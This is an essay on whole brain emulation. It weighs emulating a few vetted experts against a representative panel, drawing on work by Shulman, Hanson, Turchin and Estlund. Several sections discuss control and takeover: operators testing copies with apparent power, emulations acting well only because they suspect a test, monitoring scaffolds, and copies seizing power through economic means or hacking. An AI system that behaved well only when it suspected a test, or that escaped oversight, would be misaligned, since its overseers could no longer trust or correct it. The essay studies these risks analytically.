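# Whose minds to emulate: a few vetted experts or a representative panel

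## What is decided when someone chooses whose brain to emulate?

Whole brain emulation would mean running a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has done it. The resulting digital person would be an *emulation* (also called an "upload" or "em"), and the person whose brain is modeled is the *template*. Some researchers hope that emulations could arrive before AI far more capable than people, or at least take charge of developing such AI. Any such plan would require someone to choose the templates.

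The people whose brains are emulated could be a small group who pass demanding checks of competence, character or expertise, or a larger panel who together resemble the population or carry its mandate. Few people have written about this exact choice, so most of the relevant material comes from political philosophy, citizens' assemblies and attempts to ask the public what values AI should have. How much the choice matters depends on what an emulation is and what its operators could do with it.

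### Scan, model, run

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Its example is a language model that has learned from someone's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Anyone who chooses a person to emulate for her judgement wants that judgement to carry over to situations nobody has faced before, where a simulation is likely to fail.

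The first of the three steps in emulating a brain is to scan it, which with present methods destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which.

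A map of connections doesn't show how the neurons behave, so the second step is to build a working model. This requires the rules for how neurons respond to their inputs and how connections change with experience. According to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the rules for neurons' responses, which cover milliseconds to seconds, are probably within reach, while the slower changes behind learning are the critical uncertainty. A model without those changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. The third step is to run the model on a computer and connect it to a real or virtual body, so that it receives sensory input and can act.

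Most of the safeguards in an ordinary appointment are by-products of biology. A minister or a judge has one body, gets tired, and eventually retires or dies. Once emulated, a person also exists as a file, and the emulation would have none of these limits. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon points out that operators could copy a digital mind as fast as they can copy software. They could also save it when it was most productive and return to that version whenever its mood or views drifted. Salamon adds, half joking, that Big Brother could use the same method to keep someone's goals fixed.

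Copies of one person might also act together in ways that no group of colleagues does. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could help solve global coordination problems, but they could also be capable and coordinated enough to override human values. This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has an emulation to test it on. If it is even partly right, choosing a single person to emulate may mean choosing the character of an entire workforce or ruling class.

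### Why anyone would want emulations first

The *emulation-first path* is a strategy in which human emulations precede, or take charge of, the development of AI far more capable than people. Salamon's talk summarizes the case for it, focusing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Salamon argues that such a system could have an enormous range of possible goals, that most ways of rearranging the world on a large scale would kill us, and that building a powerful AI that would spare our arrangements is like threading a needle. Emulations look easier because they are "a relatively known quantity" and "have our values".

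The rest of the case is about time and control. Salamon imagines an arms race in which the leader is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader's emulations run a thousand times faster than biological brains, they would have the equivalent of four thousand years to design safety measures. Operators could also boot the same person repeatedly from the same starting point, test her each time, and give her a carefully limited role, although Salamon acknowledges that moral objections might rule this out. In the abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* Salamon adds that many fast copies could more easily monitor later, less humanlike AI.

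Some of this is out of date. The 2026 memo estimates that early emulations would run at no more than about five times human speed, each on tens of thousands of today's AI chips. At five times human speed, an emulation could do twenty years of thinking during a four-year lead. Better hardware might raise the speed, but the argument from lead time is much weaker if the speedup has to wait for that hardware.

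The claim that emulations would have our values has a different weakness, the most important one for choosing whom to emulate. An emulation would have the values of the person whose brain was copied, so whether those values are "ours" depends on who that person was. Salamon seems aware of the problem, since the slide that accompanied the remark about downsides showed soldiers marching.

Salamon treats emulation as a temporary stage. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it sooner, so the stage ends either in AGI or in a lasting halt to research. Before then, competition could erode human values, or copies of a single person could take over by economic means or by hacking. Salamon concludes that humanity's odds are "probably better" with emulations than without them, mostly because familiar minds would be in charge during the dangerous period.

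Salamon is least sure that anyone could make emulations come first. Emulation needs hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in all three also speeds up brain-inspired AI. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues this more strongly, saying that a finished emulation might help, but a half-finished project could give the brain's algorithms to people building dangerous AI. Interest in emulation has continued despite these doubts. The Foresight Institute's *Advancing safe AI neurotech BCI and WBE for AI alignment* describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley in May 2024, where 60 experts discussed emulation and neurotechnology as aids to AI safety.

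### Four choices inside one

Choosing between a few experts and a representative panel involves four decisions: how many templates there will be, who selects them, what filter a candidate must pass, and what their mandate is. The mandate covers what they may decide, for how long, and who can take the authority away. Each of the two familiar options usually comes with its own combination of answers.

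| Choice | Small vetted group | Representative panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of templates | A handful | Dozens or hundreds |
| Who selects | The project's founders, or a board of experts | A lottery, an electorate, or some mixture |
| Filter | Demanding tests of ability, character and past conduct | Quotas for traits such as age, sex and region, with few exclusions |
| Mandate | Often broad and open-ended, since it rests on trust in these particular people | Usually narrower, with a time limit and some way for the public to withdraw it |

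A group's size, how representative it is, and whether its members are vetted can be decided separately. Suppose an international body can emulate people and must choose whose emulations will supervise the development of AI. It could draw two hundred adults by lottery, with quotas to match the world's population by region, age and sex. Psychologists could then interview all of them, dismiss anyone who shows signs of cruelty or habitual dishonesty, and draw replacements from the same quota. This would produce a heavily screened panel. The same body could instead hold a worldwide election for five seats, open to any adult who wants to stand. This would produce a small group with a popular mandate, vetted only by the voters.

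Separating these choices is useful because an objection tends to apply to only one of them. If the founders are accused of picking their friends, picking fifty friends instead of five does not answer the objection, because the problem is who does the selecting. An election may not do much to prevent one dishonest template from being run in a million copies, since voters fairly often elect dishonest people. That risk calls for a better filter or a mandate that limits copying. A group might also pass every test of wisdom and still lack legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind others.

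Emulation also complicates two of the four choices in ways that ordinary politics does not. If the operators run one of two hundred templates in ten thousand copies and the rest in one copy each, the templates do not have an equal voice. A panel's mandate would therefore have to fix the number of copies as well as the number of people, or the representativeness secured by the lottery would be lost. Terms of office are also harder to define, because when a five-year term ends, the operators could restore the member from a backup made on the first day. Someone would need to have settled beforehand whether that counts as keeping the same office-holder, installing a new one, or seizing power illegitimately.

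### How far off the technology is

All of this is hypothetical and will probably remain so for a long time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Complete connectomes exist for a worm with about 300 neurons and for the adult fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. People fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

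Human-scale brain simulations exist in a loose sense. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Max Schons, project lead of the 2025 report, describes a 2024 effort at Fudan University that ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120th of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. The researchers had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan of a team member's brain. That scientist, who was readily available, is the nearest thing so far to a human template. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, though whether this is feasible or useful remains an open question.

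The most active work in 2026 is on flies. In March the company Eon Systems drew wide attention with a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to groom itself and then eats. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), reports that the brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The model steers the body through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn those signals into steps. The team set the links between brain and body partly by hand, and the model largely lacks learning and hormonal changes.

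That behaviour may not all come from the fly's own wiring. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the 302-neuron wiring of a worm to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly. Since worms have no legs, the walking came from the translator, and the team calls its own model biologically meaningless. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

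In November, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran a stricter test in *The cyborg fly*, simulating two maps of the entire fly nervous system, one from a female and one from a male, and labelling every engineered part that stood in for missing biology. The wiring alone was enough to extend the proboscis to sugar and stiffen a leg against a push, but not to hold the body upright, walk on six legs or fly stably.

The worm result matters for choosing templates because an emulation could look and talk like the person a committee had vetted, or the public had elected, but lack whatever made that person worth choosing. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard criteria for judging whether an emulation is faithful. Neuroscientists also disagree about what a scan would need to capture. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them for *What are memories made of?* and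 found that 70.5% placed long-term memory mainly in the pattern and strength of connections, but there was no clear consensus on which physical features matter. Small errors might do real damage. The 2026 memo compares the effects of slightly wrong learning rules to those of long-term drug use. The person would be recognisable, but with altered emotions and personality, and screening the template would tell you little about the character of such an emulation.

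Schons's optimistic guess for the first human brain emulation is the late 2040s, but he would not be surprised if it took 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first models to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. A generic model would not copy any one person, so there would be nobody to vet or elect. The choice of whose brain to emulate arises only later, when the technology can preserve a particular person.

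AI is moving much faster than that. The memo forecasts that AGI will probably arrive within five to ten years, and human emulation some years later. If so, the literal emulation-first path, in which emulations arrive before AGI, is nearly ruled out. The other version, in which emulations come later and take charge of AI's further development, is still possible. Salamon's talk also mentions that a partly controlled AGI might build the emulations, which would then build something more sophisticated. According to the memo, most of the value of emulation lies in a world that has paused AI development long enough for emulation technology to mature, but such a world is unlikely.

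Even if human brain emulation is unlikely, the choice of whose brains to emulate deserves early thought because the time for making it could be short. With very capable AI doing the research, the memo estimates three to twelve months to work out the neurons' rules, two to four months for trials on mice and two to four months for the human scan, though the whole process could easily take longer. Citizens and governments would have perhaps a year or two to agree on whose brains to use, and the scan would be irreversible for the person scanned and possibly for everyone else. The questions about people, unlike those about neurons, can be studied before microscopes improve. Salamon's abstract argues in favour of emulation that psychologists already know a good deal about human beings, so a project could prepare to select candidates, and design the institutions they would work in, well before anyone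 can scan them.

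## What is the case for emulating a few carefully vetted people?

The basic reason for vetting is to avoid making many copies of someone who is cruel or hungry for power. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose a selection procedure to address this concern. They expect the first emulation to become superintelligent, and compare choosing the person to emulate to choosing what sort of god we would like to have.

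### A selection procedure modelled on NASA's

Feygin and colleagues first looked at how people are chosen for other unusual roles. A candidate for US president has to meet only a few formal requirements, such as age and citizenship. They think this approach may work in a country with checks and balances, but they advise against choosing the first upload by popular election. They prefer the qualities people look for in a Supreme Court justice, including impartiality and wisdom, though they also want a competent researcher. This led them to NASA's early astronauts, volunteers with technical backgrounds who trained for a year before specialising.

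The proposal's ideal candidate is a volunteer aged 21 to 65 who is friendly, averse to conflict and has a record of helping others. The proposal describes the right values using a standard list of ten from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The candidate should care about the welfare of all people and of nature (universalism) and about the people close to them (benevolence). They should also value achievement, independence and new experiences, and care relatively little about power or tradition.

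Some of these choices rest on research into which values are associated with life satisfaction. Life satisfaction is a weak basis for trusting someone. A contented person might stay pleasant for centuries and still misuse power. Marking candidates down for valuing tradition would also penalize many religious people.

Selection would have three stages. The project would first advertise as widely as possible, collect basic medical and personal information, and ask for a short essay on why the applicant wants to be uploaded. Applicants who passed would take tests of personality, values and intelligence. Feygin and colleagues would make these tests deliberately long and tedious to discourage anyone who wasn't committed, with staff available by phone to help applicants who can't read. Finally, shortlisted candidates would live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could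 afford. This would let the researchers see how candidates behaved outside the application process, and give candidates time to back out.

The exclusions cover anyone with a significant brain injury, a stroke or dementia, anyone with a diagnosis such as schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or antisocial personality disorder, and anyone convicted of a violent crime. They also cover the project's own staff and their close relatives. The Human Genome Project had a similar rule because its laboratory staff might have felt pressure to donate DNA. Feygin and colleagues add that nobody could stay objective while emulating a friend or relative.

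They would also recruit in every country and, if they could upload several people, choose them from different ethnic and cultural backgrounds. They think people will more readily accept an emulation that speaks their language and knows their traditions, and that the people uploaded will be less lonely if others are in the same position. These reasons have little to do with representation, and the researchers would make the choice without giving the cultures in question a say.

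In their conclusion, Feygin and colleagues add that the first person uploaded should have experience in AI research, and that they would prefer to upload a team of AI safety researchers together, in case one emulation goes rogue. This shrinks the pool from most of the world's adults to one small profession, which makes the help for applicants who can't read rather pointless. Many candidates would also know the people running the project, which is uncomfortably close to what the rule about staff and relatives is meant to prevent. A project could still look for AI safety researchers from many countries, but they would probably differ more in nationality than in outlook.

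### One person, prepared for years

In the working draft *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so something has to stop everyone from building one. He proposes an "AI Nanny", an idea from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which would monitor the whole world to prevent this. Turchin would base it on an emulated human because we know how humans tend to go wrong and because an emulation would find it hard to improve itself. He estimates that the emulation would take up about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes but have only a human working memory, so it could not understand its own code. He also estimates that running it a thousand times faster would raise its performance only by roughly the logarithm of a thousand, a factor of between three and seven depending on the base.

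The person chosen as the template would study moral philosophy, programming and AI safety, perhaps for years, and pass tests along the way. They would have to be selfless and "copy-positive", meaning content to exist as many copies that operators often restart. Doctors would then euthanise the volunteer and scan the brain. In return, the volunteer would get immortality, "some form of global power" and eternal fame, or possibly hatred. Turchin would like a council of different minds, but he notes that people are used to being governed by one person, and that one template run as many copies might be enough.

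Turchin acknowledges that humans abuse power, that their moods fluctuate, and that an emulation might feel like a prisoner or a slave. He knows of nobody suitable, and warns that anyone who seems ideal could be a psychopath. He calls this a "winner's curse", after the bidder who wins an auction by overestimating the item's value. The top scorer on any imperfect test of character owes part of the score to luck or faking. If half the variation in scores comes from those sources, we should expect the winner to be only about half as far above average as the score suggests. An offer of immortality and global power makes this worse, because it attracts the people with the most reason to fake.

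His main remedy is a scaffold of narrow AI that would record the emulation's thoughts, regulate its emotions, reward useful behaviour and monitor it for mental illness. This might well help, but a person whose emotions and rewards others control no longer acts purely on the character that the project spent years selecting. Much of the safety would come from the scaffold, and whoever set the rewards would have a good deal of the power.

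### Choosing for philosophical competence

Other advocates of emulation would select the first few batches of people for philosophical competence. They see emulation mainly as a way to avoid extinction from AI, and they don't require every emulation to know exactly what it ought to want, since most people don't know that either. Some could work it out later, once the danger had passed. Selecting good philosophers is meant to keep the early batches from locking in a misconception before then.

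Critics worry about what people would do with the resources of whole stars or galaxies. Some might do terrible things on an enormous scale, and others might waste most of the future's potential. Critics can accept that careful selection would ease this worry and still object to the plan. Philosophical competence tends to go with atheism, so a group selected for competence would have a far higher proportion of atheists than humanity does. Many people would oppose the project because they didn't share the candidates' views. It is also unclear why the first people emulated would choose to upload everyone else once they had power.

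The critics also object that power corrupts. A more unusual version of this worry is that selfish values might be correct, or that careful reflection might tend to lead to them. If so, the best philosophers might be the first to become selfish, and selecting people who reflect well would not protect the rest of us.

Advocates answer that good government of an emulation society could prevent the worst outcomes. Surveillance might be easier among digital minds, although the possible suffering would be far larger, and advocates admit that our record is poor, since we have factory farms despite laws against cruelty to animals. They are less troubled by wasting 10 or 20% of the future's potential, because they are mainly trying to keep everyone alive and they doubt that there are "correct" values to miss. They have less to say about why the first people emulated would share power. An advocate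 can't guarantee himself a place among them. He can only promise to fight for one and, if he gets in, to bring in many like-minded people next, which is hardly reassuring to anyone outside that circle.

The critics would rather pause AI for decades, work out how philosophy makes progress, and only then build AI that is good at philosophy. But they consider emulating carefully selected people more or less acceptable, though much scarier, if someone can solve the political problems. Both sides accept that selection would improve the character of the first emulations, but they disagree about how much trust that justifies. The plan also doesn't yet include a response to the people who would oppose it.

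### Testing the premises

All these proposals rely on roughly the same argument. Early emulations may make irreversible decisions. People differ in competence and character, and a selection process can detect the differences. A small group is also quicker to assemble and easier to watch than a large one. A project should therefore emulate a few of the best people it can find.

**Early decisions may be irreversible.** The usual reason is that humanity probably couldn't keep up with a vast population of fast copies, even copies of one person, as Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns. Shulman adds that a government could copy one saved emulation billions of times to staff its army, police and bureaucracy, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its views drifted. This could protect either a liberal democratic constitution or an appalling dictatorship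 indefinitely.

This premise is plausible for a mature technology but much weaker for the first few emulations. If these are as slow and costly to run as predicted in the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition, there will be only a handful at the start, and operators could still pause them and look for problems. Turchin similarly argues that an emulation, unlike a badly designed superintelligence, would not kill everybody the first time someone switched it on. The dangerous moment comes later, when copies are cheap and the emulations hold real power. Irreversibility also counts against small groups in one way, because a blind spot shared by five similar people could become as permanent as their wisdom.

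**People differ in competence and character**, and the case for vetting depends on those differences surviving a drastic change of circumstances. A professor may be scrupulously honest when she has a modest budget, a dean above her and colleagues who can complain. The people choosing whom to emulate need to know how she would behave with ten thousand copies of herself and nobody able to overrule her. No human being has been in that situation. If great power changes people more than they differ to begin with, choosing the best candidate will help only a little.

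**A selection process can detect the differences.** Ordinary interviews and tests are easy to game, which is presumably why Feygin and colleagues want candidates to live alongside the researchers. Emulation allows better tests. Shulman suggests putting copies of an emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observers examine the software directly. A project could give one copy apparent control of an army and see what it did. If it behaved well, the operators could use a version saved before the test, which would know nothing about it. No employer has been able to do this, and I think it is the best reason to expect vetting to work better for emulations than for politicians.

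The tests are limited because an emulation that knows its operators stage situations will suspect that any unusual offer of power is another test, and an AI safety researcher would suspect it sooner than most. Good behaviour under those conditions may show only that the emulation is careful. The most revealing tests would also come after the volunteer's biological death, since present scanning methods destroy the brain. Turchin lists failing these tests among the risks a volunteer would have to accept. A project that scanned twenty people to run the best three would have to decide what it owed the people it didn't run.

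The destructive scan also affects who applies. Sane people have joined expeditions and flown early aircraft despite terrible odds, so a project would find volunteers. But they would tend to tolerate risk well, and a few might be fanatics. The cautious people whom a safety project most needs would be among the most likely to decline. The long residential stage that Feygin and colleagues propose could make this worse, because it gives people with doubts time to leave.

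**A small group is quicker to assemble and easier to watch.** Five people need fewer chips and fewer observers than two hundred. But vetting is slow. Turchin's candidate might prepare for years, and Feygin and colleagues want their final stage to last as long as the funding does. A project might have only a year or two to choose, so it could use this kind of vetting only if the vetting had begun well beforehand.

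Copies are easier to monitor in one way, because whatever observers learn about one fresh copy applies to every other copy of the same saved state. But any flaw they miss will also be in every copy. Shulman describes a partial solution for rival countries that don't trust one another. Each would contribute copies of its own template to joint inspection teams, and every team member could raise the alarm independently. This works only if the templates have different loyalties, so it is a reason to choose several dissimilar people rather than one exceptional person or five who trained together.

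### Even the best people have interests of their own

Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading*, part of a series of essays on AI and ethics, that human uploads are not aligned, "not even the best of them", so even if the tests work and a project finds some of the most decent people alive, that would not be enough. He distinguishes having human values from sharing the interests of other humans. Stalin, for example, had human desires, but they did not benefit the citizens of Russia. A fully aligned agent would want only what was best for the people it served and would value its own survival only as a means of helping them, which is more selfless than even very good parents are.

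Laws, police and locks keep people in check because no individual is vastly more capable than the rest. Dearnaley thinks uploads would escape these controls by running faster, copying themselves and improving themselves. He imagines someone who uploads early and upgrades to an IQ of 1,000, then meets a person with Stalin's morals who has reached 10,000. Even a very moral person with such powers might become an autocrat who micromanages everyone else. The only practical safeguard he sees is a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as smart as the smartest upload. He therefore thinks we would have to solve AI alignment before uploads could be safe, which reverses the usual argument that uploads could help us solve it.

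One of his readers replied that a project could edit, monitor and control an upload. The reader argued that neuroscientists already know a good deal about the brain, and that with full access to a running one they could experiment until it was better aligned than an unfamiliar artificial network. The reader called this dystopian, and would accept it only if humanity's survival were at stake. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Whole brain emulation* lists a 2012 talk by Shulman on a related possibility, entitled "Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?" If the answer is yes, vetting the person matters less, because a project could start with an ordinary person and correct the faults. But someone would then have to vet the editors, because they would be choosing the upload's values.

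A better reply is that Dearnaley sets a standard no human can meet, while a project would have to choose among the options it had. If emulations are coming anyway, an honest and mild-tempered template is safer than a ruthless one, even though both are flawed. His evidence from history is also weaker than it looks. He says that a vanishingly small proportion of autocrats have served their citizens well, but he concedes that autocrats may be a biased sample, since the people who seize power are seldom the ones a careful committee would pick.

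This reply justifies vetting, but Dearnaley's argument still shows that nobody should hold such power unchecked, however well they did in the tests. The argument also applies to the members of a representative panel, since none of them is aligned with everyone else either. However, a larger and more varied group has more people who might object.

### What happens if nobody chooses

A project that declines to choose whom to emulate leaves the choice to others, most likely employers and investors. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out what they would do. He imagines a contract lawyer who has become an upload and is willing to copy herself whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. Each copy can start work at once, so she keeps copying herself until the wages of contract lawyers fall to the lowest she would accept. Lawyers who want more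 lose their jobs, and her copies come to make up a large share of the profession.

The same thing would happen in one trade after another. Lenders would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay the cost of their new brains and bodies. Hanson expects the values of the few people who would work for the least to become dominant among uploads. If scanning is expensive or computers are cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job.

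Hanson points out that computers keep getting cheaper while politicians hold uploading back, so the first people uploaded after a long delay can copy themselves more cheaply and run faster. Delay, including delay for careful vetting, therefore increases their advantage over everyone who comes later.

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects a somewhat larger group of originals. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, gives his figure as a few hundred people, perhaps as many as a thousand. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, thinks Hanson's emulations are too much like ordinary people. Writing for Econlib (2016), he asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. They disagree about how strange the result would be, but in both accounts the market selects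 for productivity and nobody checks for wisdom or concern for others.

Shulman explains that the pressure might go further because an employer could use a fresh copy of the same alert emulation for each short task and delete that copy afterwards. This might multiply output several times, but only with emulations that don't mind deletion. A country that banned the practice could fall behind within weeks if its rivals' economies were doubling that fast.

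Emulations that regard deletion as routine would also have an advantage in war. Shulman imagines a state that could destroy its enemy with a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its population to the retaliation. People who care about their own lives would never accept this. Such emulations might, because new copies could soon replace the dead. He therefore recommends shaping the first emulations through "careful selection, testing, and cultivation" before competition shapes them.

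Hanson disagrees with part of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that keeping values identical across a large population is expensive, and that a workforce of brief copies from one saved mind would innovate less, because copies that have adapted to different jobs can't easily merge what they have learned. Property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the coordination that Shulman has in mind. An emulation could even agree before it was copied that the copy's life would end when it could no longer cover its costs. This is a good objection to the idea that one clan of copies would take over the world. It gives much less support to the idea that markets would pick good templates, and Hanson's 1994 essay suggests that they would not.

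The economic argument depends on an assumption that now looks doubtful. Hanson supposed that human-level AI would be harder to develop than emulation, so uploads would be the cheapest skilled workers. If human-level AI is developed first, employers will have less reason to copy lawyers. The templates might then come from organizations with another use for loyal digital people, such as armies or intelligence services. Turchin speculates that the first upload could be a member of the military, perhaps someone already terminally ill.

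Deliberately choosing decent and competent people looks better than any of these defaults. But a panel drawn by lottery would also be a deliberate choice, so the comparison supports choosing with care and leaves open whether the group should be small. Hanson also warns that, without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban on uploading in one country would only delay it until another country did it. Similarly, if a project held to high standards, a rival could scan somebody else and copy that person more freely. To prevent this, the project or its emulations would need the power to restrain everyone else, and that power is what makes their character so important.

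## Does being wiser or more trustworthy give anyone the right to decide for everyone?

Suppose the vetting works, and a project finds seven people who are kinder, more honest and better informed about AI than almost anyone alive. It emulates them faithfully and gives the emulations the means to stop any laboratory in the world. They order a company in Toronto to shut down an AI system. When the engineers ask why they should obey, the emulations reply that they are better at judging these things. That may well be true, but philosophers have argued since Plato about whether better judgment gives someone the right to be obeyed.

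### What a right to rule is

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, defines a state's legitimacy as a complex moral right to be the only body that imposes binding duties on its subjects, to have them comply, and to use force against those who refuse. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, separates authority from legitimacy. People have *authority* if their commands create a moral duty to obey, and *legitimacy* if the process behind their commands makes it morally permissible to enforce them. One can exist without the other, so it might be permissible for the seven emulations to cut the power to the Toronto data centre even if the engineers had no duty to help.

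Good results are not enough for legitimacy. Simmons compares the state to a business, which can be efficient, generous and useful to its willing clients without having any right to make you a client. He would call such a business *justified*, meaning that it is good to have around, but a right over you has to come from its dealings with you. An institution can therefore be legitimate for some people and not others. If the staff of one laboratory freely agreed to obey the emulations, the emulations would gain a right over them but not over the staff of the laboratory across the street.

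Public acceptance alone does not give anyone the right to rule either. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" for people's belief in a regime's authority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, and many social scientists still do. Simmons objects that people often come to feel loyal to whoever holds irresistible power over them. If belief were enough, a government could gain the right to rule by indoctrination. Emulations make this worry more serious, because thousands of fast copies could write a different persuasive letter to every citizen. A government can also have the right to rule while being very unpopular.

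Finally, people confuse legitimacy with legality. A regime is lawful if it came to power and governs under its country's accepted rules. Simmons counts this in a regime's favour, but he doesn't think it shows that the regime has a right over any particular person. An emulation project might break no law only because no legislature had yet written one that covered it.

Simmons agrees with John Locke that only free and informed consent creates the right to rule. Hardly anyone has consented to the state they live in, and most states began in violence, as David Hume pointed out. By this very demanding standard, neither seven experts nor an elected panel would have the right to rule anyone who hadn't agreed.

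Immanuel Kant tried to justify political authority without consent by arguing that nobody's rights are secure without a common authority, so everyone has a duty to live under one. A project's founders could similarly argue that nobody is safe unless someone controls AI, so everyone has a duty to accept a controller. Simmons replies that Kant never properly explains why a duty to join some civil society means a duty to obey the particular state you live in. Likewise, even if the founders showed that the world needs a body to supervise AI, they would still have to show why it should be theirs.

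### Expert and boss

Estlund looks for a standard that is easier to meet than everyone's consent but still rules out government by whoever happens to be right. His main opponent is *epistocracy*, rule by those who know best. He breaks the argument for it into three claims:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on who makes the decision.
2. A relatively small number of people know those standards better than everyone else does.
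3. Their superior knowledge gives them political authority over everyone else.

Estlund accepts the first two claims, which opponents of epistocracy often attack. If no decision were better than any other, campaigners for civil rights would be confused about what they were doing. And if some people judge politics very badly, others must judge it better. But he rejects the step from knowledge to authority, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". To the political expert, he would say, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about your illness than you do, but the right to operate on you comes mainly from your consent.

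Estlund's principle is that nobody may rightfully coerce another person without a justification that is acceptable from all *qualified* points of view. A mistaken point of view can still be qualified, unless it is, for example, crazy or vicious. A Nazi's objection to racial equality therefore carries no weight, but an atheist's objection to rule by the pope counts even if the pope really does communicate directly with God. Estlund argues that any claim that a particular group is the wisest will be unacceptable from some qualified point of view, so the group's wisdom can't justify its power even if the claim is true.

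This creates a serious problem for a project that chooses philosophers, because many of them would probably be atheists. A devout Muslim or Catholic could doubt that these people understand what matters in life. On Estlund's principle, her doubt would be enough as long as it was neither crazy nor vicious, and she wouldn't have to prove that they judge badly.

Estlund argues that epistocracy needs a justification that democracy does not, even if people can reasonably doubt both. Epistocracy formally and permanently subjects some people to others, whereas a democratic majority rules the minority only on the decision at hand, and the minority may win later votes. This argument is even stronger against emulated rulers, who might never die. But it would also count against a panel drawn by lottery if its members stayed in power indefinitely.

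Estlund doesn't think fairness alone is enough. Flipping a coin would treat everyone equally, since no one would have any influence over the result, but nobody wants to be governed that way. He wants the most competent arrangement that is acceptable to every qualified point of view.

Estlund and the economist Bryan Caplan debated this in Cato Unbound in 2006. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy*, Estlund said that he didn't need to share people's doubts about rule by economists or college graduates, as long as the doubts were reasonable. Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us", and that requiring general acceptability comes very close to assuming democracy from the start.

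Estlund can answer part of this, because his requirement doesn't mention voting and could support some other system. But he never fully defines a qualified point of view, and says openly that he will draw the line as his argument requires. Depending on where he draws it, the requirement might be so strict that it rules out every arrangement, or so loose that it allows rule by experts. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that Estlund's case doesn't rule out every form of epistocracy, although he too thinks that greater expertise doesn't necessarily warrant greater authority.

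### Biases that nobody can find

Estlund tests his view against a mild and rather attractive form of epistocracy, John Stuart Mill's proposal to give everyone at least one vote and educated people more. Estlund grants that a well-educated population will tend to govern itself better than a badly educated one. This seems to imply that the educated part of a mixed population should have extra votes.

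His reply, the *demographic objection*, is that educated people may share some other trait that harms their judgement more than education improves it. Literacy tests once kept many poor Black citizens in the American South from voting. Even if literate people tend to vote more wisely, other things being equal, the tests excluded the people who knew most directly about one of the country's worst injustices.

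Organisers could correct the sample by choosing educated voters in the right proportions by race, class and sex, and by religion too if a critic raises it. But some biases are hard to correct for. The group might still contain an unusual number of racists, for instance, and there might be no practical way to test for this. Estlund calls such features *latent*. Others are *conjectural*, meaning that nobody has identified them but someone reasonably suspects that they exist. In *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), Estlund gives an example of a bias that nobody would think to look for. Highly educated people might, for some complicated reason, be more sexually frustrated than others, and might therefore govern with an irrational puritanism.

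If a project chose fifty philosophers to emulate, balanced by country, sex and religion, people could still object. One critic might say that philosophers are unusually willing to follow an argument to a conclusion most people find monstrous, and people disagree about whether that is a great strength or a disaster. Another might notice that all fifty have agreed to let technicians slice up their brains, and wonder what else such people have in common. A third might have no particular trait in mind, but remember how often privileged groups have mistaken their own outlook for wisdom. Estlund would count all three objections as reasonable, and any one of them would be enough to defeat the claim that the philosophers' wisdom gives them the right to decide for everyone.

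Emulation might weaken the objection in one respect, because the tests on copies that Shulman suggested could reveal prejudices that nobody could detect in an ordinary voter. But the tests would be much less useful for finding conjectural features, because testers have to know what to look for. If the testers were philosophers too, they might well share the blind spot.

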